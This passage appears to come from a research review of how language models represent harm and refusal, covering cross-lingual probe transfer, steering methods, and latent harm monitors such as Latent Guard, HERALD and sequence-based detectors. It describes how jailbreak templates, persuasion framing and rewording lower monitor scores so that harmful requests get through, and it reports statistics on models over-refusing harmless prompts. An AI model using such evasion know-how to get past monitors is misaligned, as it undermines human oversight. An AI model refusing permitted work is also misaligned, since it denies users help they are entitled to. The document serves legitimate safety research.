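With the target-language examples, the models refused 67.2% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 54.5. Two existing steering methods were much less selective with the same data. CAST reached 33.6, no better than the unmodified models, and AdaSteer reached 6.8 because it made the models refuse over half of the harmless prompts. Llama became less selective without target-language examples, so a threshold from high-resource languages does not always transfer.

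The method hardly changed accuracy on a multilingual version of the MMLU exam, but this is weak evidence that it did no damage. Accuracy was only 23% to 35% before the intervention, and guessing gives 25%, so the models had little measurable ability to lose in these languages.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) proposes a related repair for Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. The method holds the English refusal direction in place in the model's hidden states while the model runs, without retraining.

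### Harder harmless prompts

The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects, so a classifier could separate them from harmful ones by topic or alarming words, as can happen in English. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) therefore tests whether the harm signal still transfers when the harmless prompts sound harmful.

They trained linear probes on English prompts and applied them, without further training, to translations into nine languages. They used an easy set and a hard set, each with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The easy set combined blatantly harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, with ordinary instructions. The hard set came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble its harmful ones. The table gives the AUROC for English and six of the nine languages.

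| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

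The probes worked almost as well in Swahili as in English on the easy set. On the hard set, they ranked more than a fifth of harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order in Swahili and did little better than chance in Amharic. In Qwen, the average AUROC fell by 0.017 for high-resource languages, 0.042 for medium-resource ones and 0.276 for low-resource ones.

Poor translation is one possible cause. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same similarity score, yet Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese, so translation quality probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But some harmless XSTest prompts depend on a word with two senses, and a translator might choose the violent one. "How do I kill a Python process?" could become a question about killing a snake,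 and this error might barely lower a general similarity score.

Another possible cause is the number of tokens a language needs. Qwen's tokenizer used about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. Once the researchers controlled for token count and translation quality, the link between language resources and the fall in AUROC was no longer statistically significant. With only nine languages, they could not separate the effect of token count from that of language resources. Hindi also needs many tokens, but its AUROC fell much less than Amharic's.

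The harmful prompts also differed between the two sets, so the harder harmless prompts may not explain the whole drop. The probes used the layer that worked best in English and were trained without data from the target languages. Their poor results show that the English signal doesn't transfer well, but a probe trained on Amharic might still detect harmful requests from the same hidden states.

Part of Aziz and colleagues' conclusion holds up in this test. When a model fails to refuse a blatantly harmful request in Swahili, its hidden states often still distinguish that request from ordinary harmless ones, as the easy set confirmed. The stronger claim in their title, that these are not representation failures, does not hold, because the signal shared with English is much worse at telling harm from alarming wording in low-resource languages. It is also unknown how selective the calibrated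 method would be on harmless prompts with alarming wording.

### Upstream, downstream and mixed failures

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, looked for both kinds of failure in the same models. They translated 385 harmful requests into 17 languages and paired each with a harmless version of similar structure and length. For example, a letter "inciting violence" became a letter "encouraging peace". They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, and classified the failure for each language at each layer:

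- **Upstream:** the harm signal is too weak to trigger refusal.
- **Downstream:** the harm signal is present, but something suppresses the refusal signal.
- **Mixed:** both signals are weak.

In each of the three models, most failures were mixed. A few were upstream, all in the lowest-resource group of languages (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese), and none were downstream.

Much of this apparent disagreement with the view that low-resource failures are "action failures" is about definitions. A harmful prompt whose score has shifted below the threshold has weakened harm and refusal signals. Ifebi and colleagues would probably call that mixed, while Aziz and colleagues emphasise that the harm is still readable.

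For *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language. These probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 in all but the lowest-resource group. They worked for Swahili, although the English-trained probes had done poorly on its hard prompts. Swahili hidden states may therefore contain information about harm that lies partly outside the directions used for English. However, the two studies used different prompts, and a probe could succeed on the *Minionese* pairs by recognising words such as "violence". In Yoruba and Zulu, even the separate probes fell close to chance in the late layers.

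A stronger harm signal did not always come with a stronger refusal signal. In Aya and Llama, languages with a stronger harm signal at the last instruction token tended to have a weaker refusal signal after it (correlations of −0.79 and −0.68). In Qwen, the two signals tended to rise together (0.53). The study did not intervene on either signal, so it cannot show what caused the failures.

The calibrated intervention provides causal evidence, and it suggests that some failures occur after harm has been detected. Among the harmful prompts that Qwen still did not refuse, the classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% as harmful, so the method had already added the direction. The figure was 50.3% for Llama and 6.3% for Gemma. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts for Qwen, but 52.1% of all harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused. A better threshold would not fix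 these cases. Some replies may have been garbled, and the judge would have counted those as non-refusals.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found a much weaker shared signal. They computed the harmful-minus-harmless difference $r_{\text{en}}$ in English and the corresponding difference $r_{\ell}$ in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They then measured how much of the English difference remained:

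$$\text{retained} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_{\text{en}}}.$$

At layer 16, the retained share was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language, except Swahili in Llama at 27%. A small share could still allow good separation if prompts within each group had very similar scores. But some values were negative, including −1.1% for Swahili in Qwen2.5, so harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones. That conflicts with the high AUROC that both Aziz and colleagues and Balani and Panda found for Swahili in Qwen with easy prompts. The results may conflict because the harmful prompts came from different test sets, but no study has compared the methods on the same prompts.

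Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers read the models' replies. Mistral complied with one harmful request, replying in coherent Swahili, so it had evidently understood what the user wanted. Other replies showed little sign that the model had understood. In Twi, for instance, a Qwen model adapted for African languages copied the prompt, repeated itself and inserted Bible verses.

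## Do harmfulness probes detect harm, or wording and topic?

The English-trained probes did little better than chance on hard prompts in Amharic, which raises doubt about what such probes detect even in English. Harmful and harmless test prompts in English usually come from different collections. For example, every harmful instruction in AdvBench ends in a full stop, while almost none of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca do. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier given only the final punctuation separates the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

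### Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's hidden state at the last layer. Each probe learned to distinguish prompts in one harmful collection from prompts in Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled correctly, first on unseen prompts from the same collections and then on prompts from three new collections.

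| Model | Harmful training set | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, whether or not they were. The prompts' form may explain much of this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would miss nearly all of AdvBench.

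These percentages depend on the probe's threshold, so they can't show whether harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this directly, using 18 datasets of ordinary prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in documents. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in the usual test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

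To find out what the probes had relied on, Fomin trained classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features and checked how much each feature's weight depended on particular datasets:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.2 without one dataset, the feature's retention is 0.1, and its usefulness as a sign of harm came largely from that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were such shortcuts. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a classifier could often predict the label from the prompt's source.

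An AUROC of 0.912 is still a substantial signal, and some directions transfer better. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation and computed directions from AdvBench and Alpaca in 12 small models. These directions had an average AUROC of at least 0.96 on two harmful collections not used in training. But this transfer could reflect a style that the harmful collections share.

### Harmless requests in harmful wording

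Wang and colleagues tested the role of wording by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should label the new requests harmless.

The probes wrongly labelled most of the cleaned requests harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained with Alpaca labelled only 9% to 21% of them harmless, depending on the collection. Across three models and two sets of harmless training prompts, the range was 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned requests into a different form, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless but alarming prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harm.

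The hidden states may still contain a harm signal, because the experiment only tests what these probes learned. Suppose a probe adds 1 to a request's score if the request is harmful and 2 if its phrasing resembles AdvBench, and flags scores above 1.5. An original AdvBench request scores 3 and an ordinary harmless one scores 0, so the probe makes no mistakes in training. A cleaned request, which is harmless but keeps the AdvBench phrasing, scores 2 and is wrongly flagged, even though the probe does respond to harm. Training doesn't correct this because every harmful request in the training data has AdvBench phrasing and no harmless one does.

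The cleaning may also have left some requests looking like misspelled harmful ones. GPT-4o was instructed to substitute harmless words that resembled the originals, and one example in its instructions changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes".

In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words had an even larger effect, lowering the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. If the edit had only removed the evidence the probes relied on, the AUROC should have been about 0.5. Instead, the probes ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones almost every time, so the edited prompts must still have differed systematically in a way that misled the probes.

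### The models' own verdicts

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, without giving them training examples. The models correctly classified 99.8% to 100% of harmless requests and 96.5% to 99.8% of harmful ones. The models therefore used information about harm that the probes failed to use on new datasets.

The comparison is not quite fair to the probes, because the models judged requests from the standard collections, where word counts also work well, and not the cleaned requests on which the probes failed. A model that reacted to the same phrasing could have scored just as highly. The models' verdicts are also stated judgements of harm, so they are only indirect evidence that the models understood the requests.

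If a probe misses information that the model's verdict reveals, the probe may have learned to read the wrong part of the hidden state, or the model may not work out the answer until someone asks. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, provide some evidence for the second explanation. They added a short instruction after the user's text telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. They then trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of that instruction and tested it on datasets left out of training.

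The instruction to label the prompt "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, which had little room to improve. Telling the model to read the message carefully changed the result by less than a point in all three. But asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped Llama and Gemma almost as much as the original instruction. Preparing to classify a prompt seems to make differences between prompts easier for a probe to detect, without necessarily producing a judgement about harm. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

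### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. For example, a criminal may want to deploy the same malware that a security team needs to analyse. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them.

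For each of five models, Schwarz computed a harmfulness direction from AdvBench and Alpaca, then set a threshold that caught about 95% of a separate group of AdvBench requests. Schwarz kept each model's direction and threshold the same for every later test. The table shows the results for the main group of 70 pairs. The first AUROC compares other AdvBench requests with XSTest's harmless prompts.

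| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

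The same thresholds blocked no more than 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. A probe can therefore pass that test and still block nearly all legitimate work on dangerous topics. XSTest's harmless prompts are mostly questions, while AdvBench's harmful ones are instructions, and this difference in form may have made the test easier.

The scores did contain some information about the requested action, since the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a fixed threshold can fail across topics just as it can across languages. Suppose that in a pair about malware, the harmful request scores 9 and the legitimate one 8, while in a pair about fraud, the harmful request scores 6 and the legitimate one 5. A threshold of 5.5 blocks the legitimate request about malware, while a threshold of 8.5 misses the harmful one about fraud.

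Even with new thresholds chosen from some of the matched pairs and tested on the rest, the rates of missed harm and wrongful blocking averaged 23% to 33%. Changing the type of classifier while keeping the broad training data mostly reduced one error and increased the other. With thresholds set by the same rule, these classifiers blocked at most 21% of legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of harmful ones.

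Classifiers did much better when trained on other matched pairs, with an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 in the three models tested, so the hidden states did contain information that distinguished the requests. However, classifiers that counted words or short strings of letters reached about 0.955 after the same training, and adding the hidden states to text-only predictions gave no measurable improvement. The pairs evidently still differed in wording. In an automated check, the topics matched in 93% of cases, but the requests had the same form in only 72%.

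Schwarz also asked Qwen 2.5 32B to pick the harmful request from each of 151 pairs of such requests. The model chose correctly in both presentation orders for 144 pairs. The probe's AUROC on the same requests was 0.824. Choosing between two requests is easier than judging one alone, but the result addresses a weakness in the earlier comparison, because here the model judged requests that were difficult for the probe.

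### More than a word count

If probes only counted words, they should perform as badly as word-counting classifiers. In the matched-pair study, text-only classifiers with the same broad training fell to an AUROC of 0.535 to 0.567, barely above chance, while the probes stayed at 0.701 or higher.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found a similar advantage within XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt it had not seen in training. Probes on four models reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a different collection of alarming prompts, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text-only classifier scored 0.640.

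Part of the probes' advantage over a word counter may come from recognising dangerous subjects in unfamiliar words, rather than from recognising harm. A language model's hidden states reflect relationships between words, such as "murder" and "kill", that a word counter misses. The OR-Bench results fit this explanation, because the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes the same problem with technical terms in biology, and proposes training probes to require evidence from several parts of a text instead of one suspicious word.

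### Two harm directions 73 degrees apart

Even if a probe's direction detects harm, other directions may detect it too. In April 2026, Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of summarising the same hidden states, at the same layer, in four small chat models. One used the state at the last prompt token. The other used max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens, so two tokens with states (1, 5) and (4, 2) give (4, 5).

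The harm directions from the two methods were 73 degrees apart on average, a cosine similarity of about 0.29. Removing one direction from another at this angle leaves most of it intact:

$$\lVert a - (\hat b^{\top}a)\,\hat b\rVert = \lVert a\rVert \sin 73^\circ \approx 0.96\,\lVert a\rVert.$$

The measurements match this calculation. After Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction, the max-pooled difference between harmful and harmless prompts kept 89% to 98% of its length. AUROC changed by no more than 0.02 for retrained detectors on max-pooled states, but fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for detectors on last-token states.

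The two directions may represent different things. Arditi and colleagues used the last-token method to find the refusal direction, so the angle between them could partly reflect the difference between harm and refusal. Max pooling can also produce a vector that matches no token's state, as in the example above, so a direction computed from it may not correspond to anything the model uses. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the methods find two views of one feature or two separate features.

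It is therefore misleading to speak of "the" harmfulness direction without giving the model, layer, tokens, pooling method and training prompts. Two studies can find very different directions and still agree on whether harm is readable. The angle between directions is also a poor guide to how well a detector will work. Tsatsos found that further training rotated the harm direction by 30 to 35 degrees in four models, yet the original probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.011.

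### Directions for different kinds of harm

Language models may not represent fraud and violence with a single harm signal. Pace and colleagues found that directions for seven kinds of harm never merged during training, and that the direction for privacy violations was especially distinct. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, and in all but one layer a single shared direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probes' weight vectors.

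The design of the probes could have produced this agreement. Shah and colleagues trained each probe on ten harmful prompts and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, using the same harmless prompts every time. Anything that distinguished the harmful prompts as a group from those ten would therefore appear in all 55 directions. Some words that strongly activated the probes had little to do with harm. "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the" were among the top ten words for both the weapons and data theft probes. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe, the new probe was also accurate, so the removed direction did not contain all the information that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

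The two views are compatible if each kind of harm has a shared part and a specific part. Let the direction for one kind be $c + a_i$, where $c$ is common to all kinds and the specific parts $a_i$ are at right angles to $c$ and to each other. If all the specific parts have the same length, the cosine similarity between two kinds is

$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2 + \lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

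This equals 0.5 when the shared and specific parts are equally long. A study could call the same directions related or distinct, depending on which part it emphasised. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports similar values for refusal, typically 0.4 to 0.6 between directions for its 11 categories, although some of these categories cover requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities rather than harmful.

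### The register argument

Some of the scepticism about probes extends to the refusal direction. According to an argument on AI safety forums, this direction mainly tracks whether a text gives an instruction or makes a statement. The evidence comes from sets of four sentences, such as an instruction and a statement about bombs, and an instruction and a statement about candles. Scores on a refusal direction differed much more between instructions and statements than between bombs and candles. If refusal depends on this difference, rewriting a harmful request as a description could avoid a refusal.

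But the direction in that experiment came from contrasting phrases of refusal, such as "I can't", with phrases of agreement, such as "Of course". Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful and harmless instructions, which had much the same register. A smaller difference in harm can also be detectable, and can affect the answer, even when the difference in register is large. The argument does expose a gap in testing, since most collections of harmful text contain requests and few contain statements.

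### What interventions add

In Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, steering a model along a harmfulness direction changed its answer to a question about harm. The question's wording stayed the same, so wording cannot explain the change. The result is evidence that the model can use the direction when it judges harm.

The test shows that the direction affects the model's verdict, but not that it represents harm precisely. If the verdict depends partly on how alarming a request sounds, intervening on a direction for alarming language could change the verdict too. Attempts to repeat the test have also had mixed results. Matched pairs show how closely the direction follows harm.

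Reblitz-Richardson combined the two approaches in OLMo-3-7B by patching parts of the hidden states between 42 pairs of matched requests. As the patches covered more of a small set of directions that distinguish moral content from neutral text, the model's moral judgements changed more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about the effect of patching a single harm direction. Wording still differed within the pairs, but a general sensitivity to wording would not easily explain why judgement and refusal responded differently to the same patches. The full causal test covered only this model, and a smaller check suggested that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B depends on broader moral content.

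Steering can also change the reason a model gives for refusing. In an example from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding a direction for knowledge-based refusals made the model talk more about what it didn't know, while adding one for safety-based refusals made it talk more about safety. The prompt was the same, so these directions carry more than a general tendency to refuse, but the experiment did not measure whether the model recognised harmfulness.

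### Controls for a convincing study

To show that a signal represents harm, a study would need to:

- take harmful and harmless prompts from the same source, matched for topic, length, punctuation and form
- include harmful and harmless statements as well as instructions
- compare the probe with text-only classifiers trained on the same prompts, including one that represents word meanings
- test on whole datasets that played no part in training
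- fix the threshold in advance, then report missed harm and blocked legitimate requests separately
- repeat the analysis with different tokens and pooling methods
- ask the model for its own verdict on the same prompts, and test comprehension separately with a paraphrase
- change the signal while keeping the prompt fixed, and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

Schwarz's pairs would suit such an intervention. A researcher could transfer the proposed harm signal from a request to deploy malware into the matching request to analyse it, then ask the model what the user wants and whether the request is harmful. If only the answer about harm changed, the signal would affect the model's judgement of harm without changing its understanding of the request.

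## How could the mismatch be detected while a model is running?

A chat model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer. A monitor can read the hidden states at that point and block the answer before anyone sees it. There are three ways to build one:

- A harm alarm goes off when the harmfulness score is high, whatever the model is about to do.
- A mismatch alarm goes off only when the harmfulness score is high and the refusal score is low.
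- A meaning readout recovers what the request asks for from the hidden states, and a second system judges whether that is harmful.

As an invented example, suppose that a harmfulness score above 2 counts as high and a refusal score below 1 counts as low.

| Request | Harmfulness score | Refusal score | Harm alarm | Mismatch alarm | Meaning readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a prescription, asked plainly | 4 | 3 | Alarm | Silent | Alarm |
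| The same request as a scene in a play | 4 | −1 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| The same request as a programming task | 0 | −1 | Silent | Silent | Alarm |
| Explain the abbreviations on a prescription | 0 | −1 | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The programming task represents a request that the model understood but did not flag. It has the same scores as the harmless question, so only the meaning readout can catch it before the answer begins. The last column assumes that the readout is accurate, the judge is sound, and the model has already worked out the request's meaning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a letter puzzle that hid the word "bomb", it started to answer before it had worked out the meaning, so a readout taken before the answer would not have revealed the harmful request.

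In this example, the mismatch alarm gives no more protection than the harm alarm. It doesn't go off on the plain request, but the model refuses that request anyway. The mismatch alarm is more useful for diagnosis, because when it goes off, the developer learns that the model recognised the harm and was still about to answer. However, it can miss cases that a harm alarm would catch. In *HARC*, some jailbreaks that worked on Qwen had moderate to high readings for both harmfulness and refusal, so a rule that requires a low refusal reading could have missed them.

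No detector covered below has been shown to detect this mismatch. The tested systems estimate whether a prompt is harmful, and some mainly estimate whether the model will refuse it. None separately tests whether the model understands the prompt.

### Latent Guard

The usual harm alarm is a logistic regression classifier trained on one layer's hidden states, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe as the baseline method. Zhao and colleagues built something simpler. Their Latent Guard compares the hidden state at the last instruction token with two averages, $\mu^+$ for harmful requests and $\mu^-$ for harmless ones. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, give the full rule:

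$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{(l)}(x),\mu^{+}_{l}\big)-\cos\big(h^{(l)}(x),\mu^{-}_{l}\big)\Big], \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x)\ge 0.$$

$L$ is the number of layers, and layer 0 is the token's initial vector. If the differences at three layers were 0.06, 0.03 and −0.03, the average would be 0.02 and Latent Guard would flag the request. The system could then cut off the model's response, as Zhao and colleagues suggest.

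Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on prompts that had jailbroken each model. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of persuasion prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify unsafe text. Latent Guard was also good at identifying harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. The harmfulness signal changed little after the researchers retrained the models to accept harmful instructions.

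The persuasion prompts were all harmful and had all got the model to comply, so each one that Latent Guard flagged may be a case where the model recognised the harm but did not refuse. But the 75% figure does not show how many harmless requests with similar persuasive framing Latent Guard would have flagged.

### The same method on reworded requests

Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on 15 open models from four developers, using 1,712 harmful prompts that sounded harmless and 536 harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The harmful prompts included requests written in slang, given a respectable justification or placed inside jailbreak framing. In one harmless prompt, the writer asked for synonyms to "murder" in an essay.

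The models themselves refused a median of 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. To compare detectors fairly, the researchers set each threshold so that the detector flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. They then counted the harmful prompts it caught:

| Detector | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | The reply | 32.1% |
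| Latent Guard | Last instruction token | 23% |
| Small neural network | Last instruction token | 36.0% |
| Word-count classifier | Text only | 23.9% |
| Small neural network | Text only, as a sentence embedding | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text only | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, moved | Last prompt token | 43.9% |

Latent Guard, as published, caught clearly fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals in 13 of the 15 models, and clearly more in none. The small neural networks were trained on 2,000 examples of each kind, compared with 100 for Latent Guard. The network that used hidden states did about as well as the one that used a sentence embedding, a vector from a separate model that summarises the text. Hidden states had a clear advantage on persuasion prompts, where a linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a linear classifier using the sentence embedding.

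Moving Latent Guard to the last prompt token made it the best detector in the table, but there it may be reading the model's decision to refuse instead of the harm in the request. Mishra and colleagues tested this with prompts on which two models, $A$ and $B$, disagreed. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that $A$'s detector gives a higher score to a prompt that $A$ refused than to one that $A$ answered. They computed

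$$\Pi_{AB}=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1.$$

If both detectors agreed on the score of every prompt and $\pi_{AB}$ were 0.7, $\pi_{BA}$ would have to be 0.3, because every prompt that $A$ refused is one that $B$ answered, and the result would be 0. If each detector followed its own model's decisions, both values could be 0.7 and the result would be 0.4.

On a separate set of 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard's median result was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last prompt token. This supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that the two tokens carry different signals, and extends it to many more models. But Mishra and colleagues tried 38 combinations of method, training data and token, and every one that clearly caught more than the model's refusals did also tracked the model's own decision. This is a problem for detecting a mismatch, because a harmfulness score that drops whenever refusal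 drops cannot show that the two differ.

Part of the apparent gain at the last prompt token also comes from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched replies for a list of refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as an answer. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised answers, or refused in words that were not on the list.

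Latent Guard at both tokens and Llama Guard 3 all missed some persuasion prompts that the models answered: 366 for Llama-3-8B, 411 for Gemma-3-12B and 568 for Qwen3-8B. In one example, a user presented a request about fraudulent activities as fraud prevention, and Gemma described common techniques for fabricating invoices. The relevant reply suggests that Gemma had understood the request by the time it answered. It may have done so without recognising the request as harmful, although it could also have represented the harm in a way that the detectors missed.

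### Harm signals before the last token

A detector that reads only the end of a prompt can miss a signal that appears earlier. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes at the last prompt token on plain harmful and benign requests, then tested them on new harmful requests, first as written and then inside jailbreak templates. XSTest again supplied harmless requests that sound alarming.

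| Share flagged by the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest requests | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Larger probes did not reliably improve detection. Each probe first compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers, and increasing this to 1,024 raised detection of wrapped requests from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo. The direction that separated missed jailbreaks from plain benign prompts lay almost entirely outside the part of the hidden state that the original probes used, with only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length inside.

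Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. Doda could automatically locate the original harmful request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks. In all 279, the probe gave a high score somewhere within the request, but the score had fallen by the last token. This may be because hidden states at the last prompt token tend to reflect whether the model will refuse, so a jailbreak that suppresses refusal may also lower the probe's score there.

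However, a high score at one token is weak evidence of harm. When Doda flagged every prompt that had a high score at any token, the rule caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. The probes were trained on the last token, so their scores at other tokens may not mean the same thing.

Doda's remedy looks at the whole sequence of hidden states across the user's text. It reduces each state to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical models of sequences, one to harmful prompts and one to benign prompts. A new prompt's score measures which model fits it better:

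$$s = \frac{1}{T}\big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T})-\log p_{\text{benign}}(z_{1:T})\big].$$

Here $z_{1:T}$ is the sequence of reduced states for $T$ tokens. If a 50-token prompt has a log-probability of −900 under the harmful model and −950 under the benign one, its score is 1. Dividing by $T$ keeps long prompts from scoring higher simply because they are long.

| Model | Requests in templates caught | Earlier misses recovered | XSTest requests wrongly flagged |
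|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

The method caught more jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms, even though its training data contained no jailbreaks. But the evaluation sets did not include harmless requests in the jailbreak templates, so the method may partly respond to the templates. Doda presents it as a way to diagnose the probes, not as a finished detector.

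The pattern Doda found, a high score on the request followed by a low one at the end, might be the basis of a mismatch alarm. Researchers would first need to show that the early score reflects harm and that the drop predicts that the model will answer. The study compared scores with the prompts' harm labels, not with the models' replies.

### Combining layers

Other detectors read several layers at once. HERALD, the detector introduced in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, measures how the harmfulness score changes from layer to layer at the last token. It learns a separate direction for each layer and summarises the resulting scores with seven numbers:

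- the score at the last layer
- the average over all layers
- the rise from the first layer to the last
- the curvature, or how sharply the trend bends
- the share of steps on which the score rises
- the first layer where the score passes a set level
- the score at that layer.

Suppose four layers have scores of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.2, the total rise is 0.4 and the score increases from each layer to the next. A small neural network with 288 parameters classifies the prompt from the seven numbers. Storing the directions for a 32-layer model takes only 262 kilobytes, and computing the scores adds negligible work.

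HERALD's average F1 over eight tests ranged from 84.7 to 89.3, depending on the model whose hidden states it read. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of targets caught, and 100 is perfect. The best of four separate guard models averaged 87.8. On WildJailbreak, HERALD scored 98.4 with OLMo 2, ahead of the best guard's 96.9. It scored only 92.1 to 95.8 with the other three models, which contradicts the paper's claim that HERALD beat all the guards on this test with every model.

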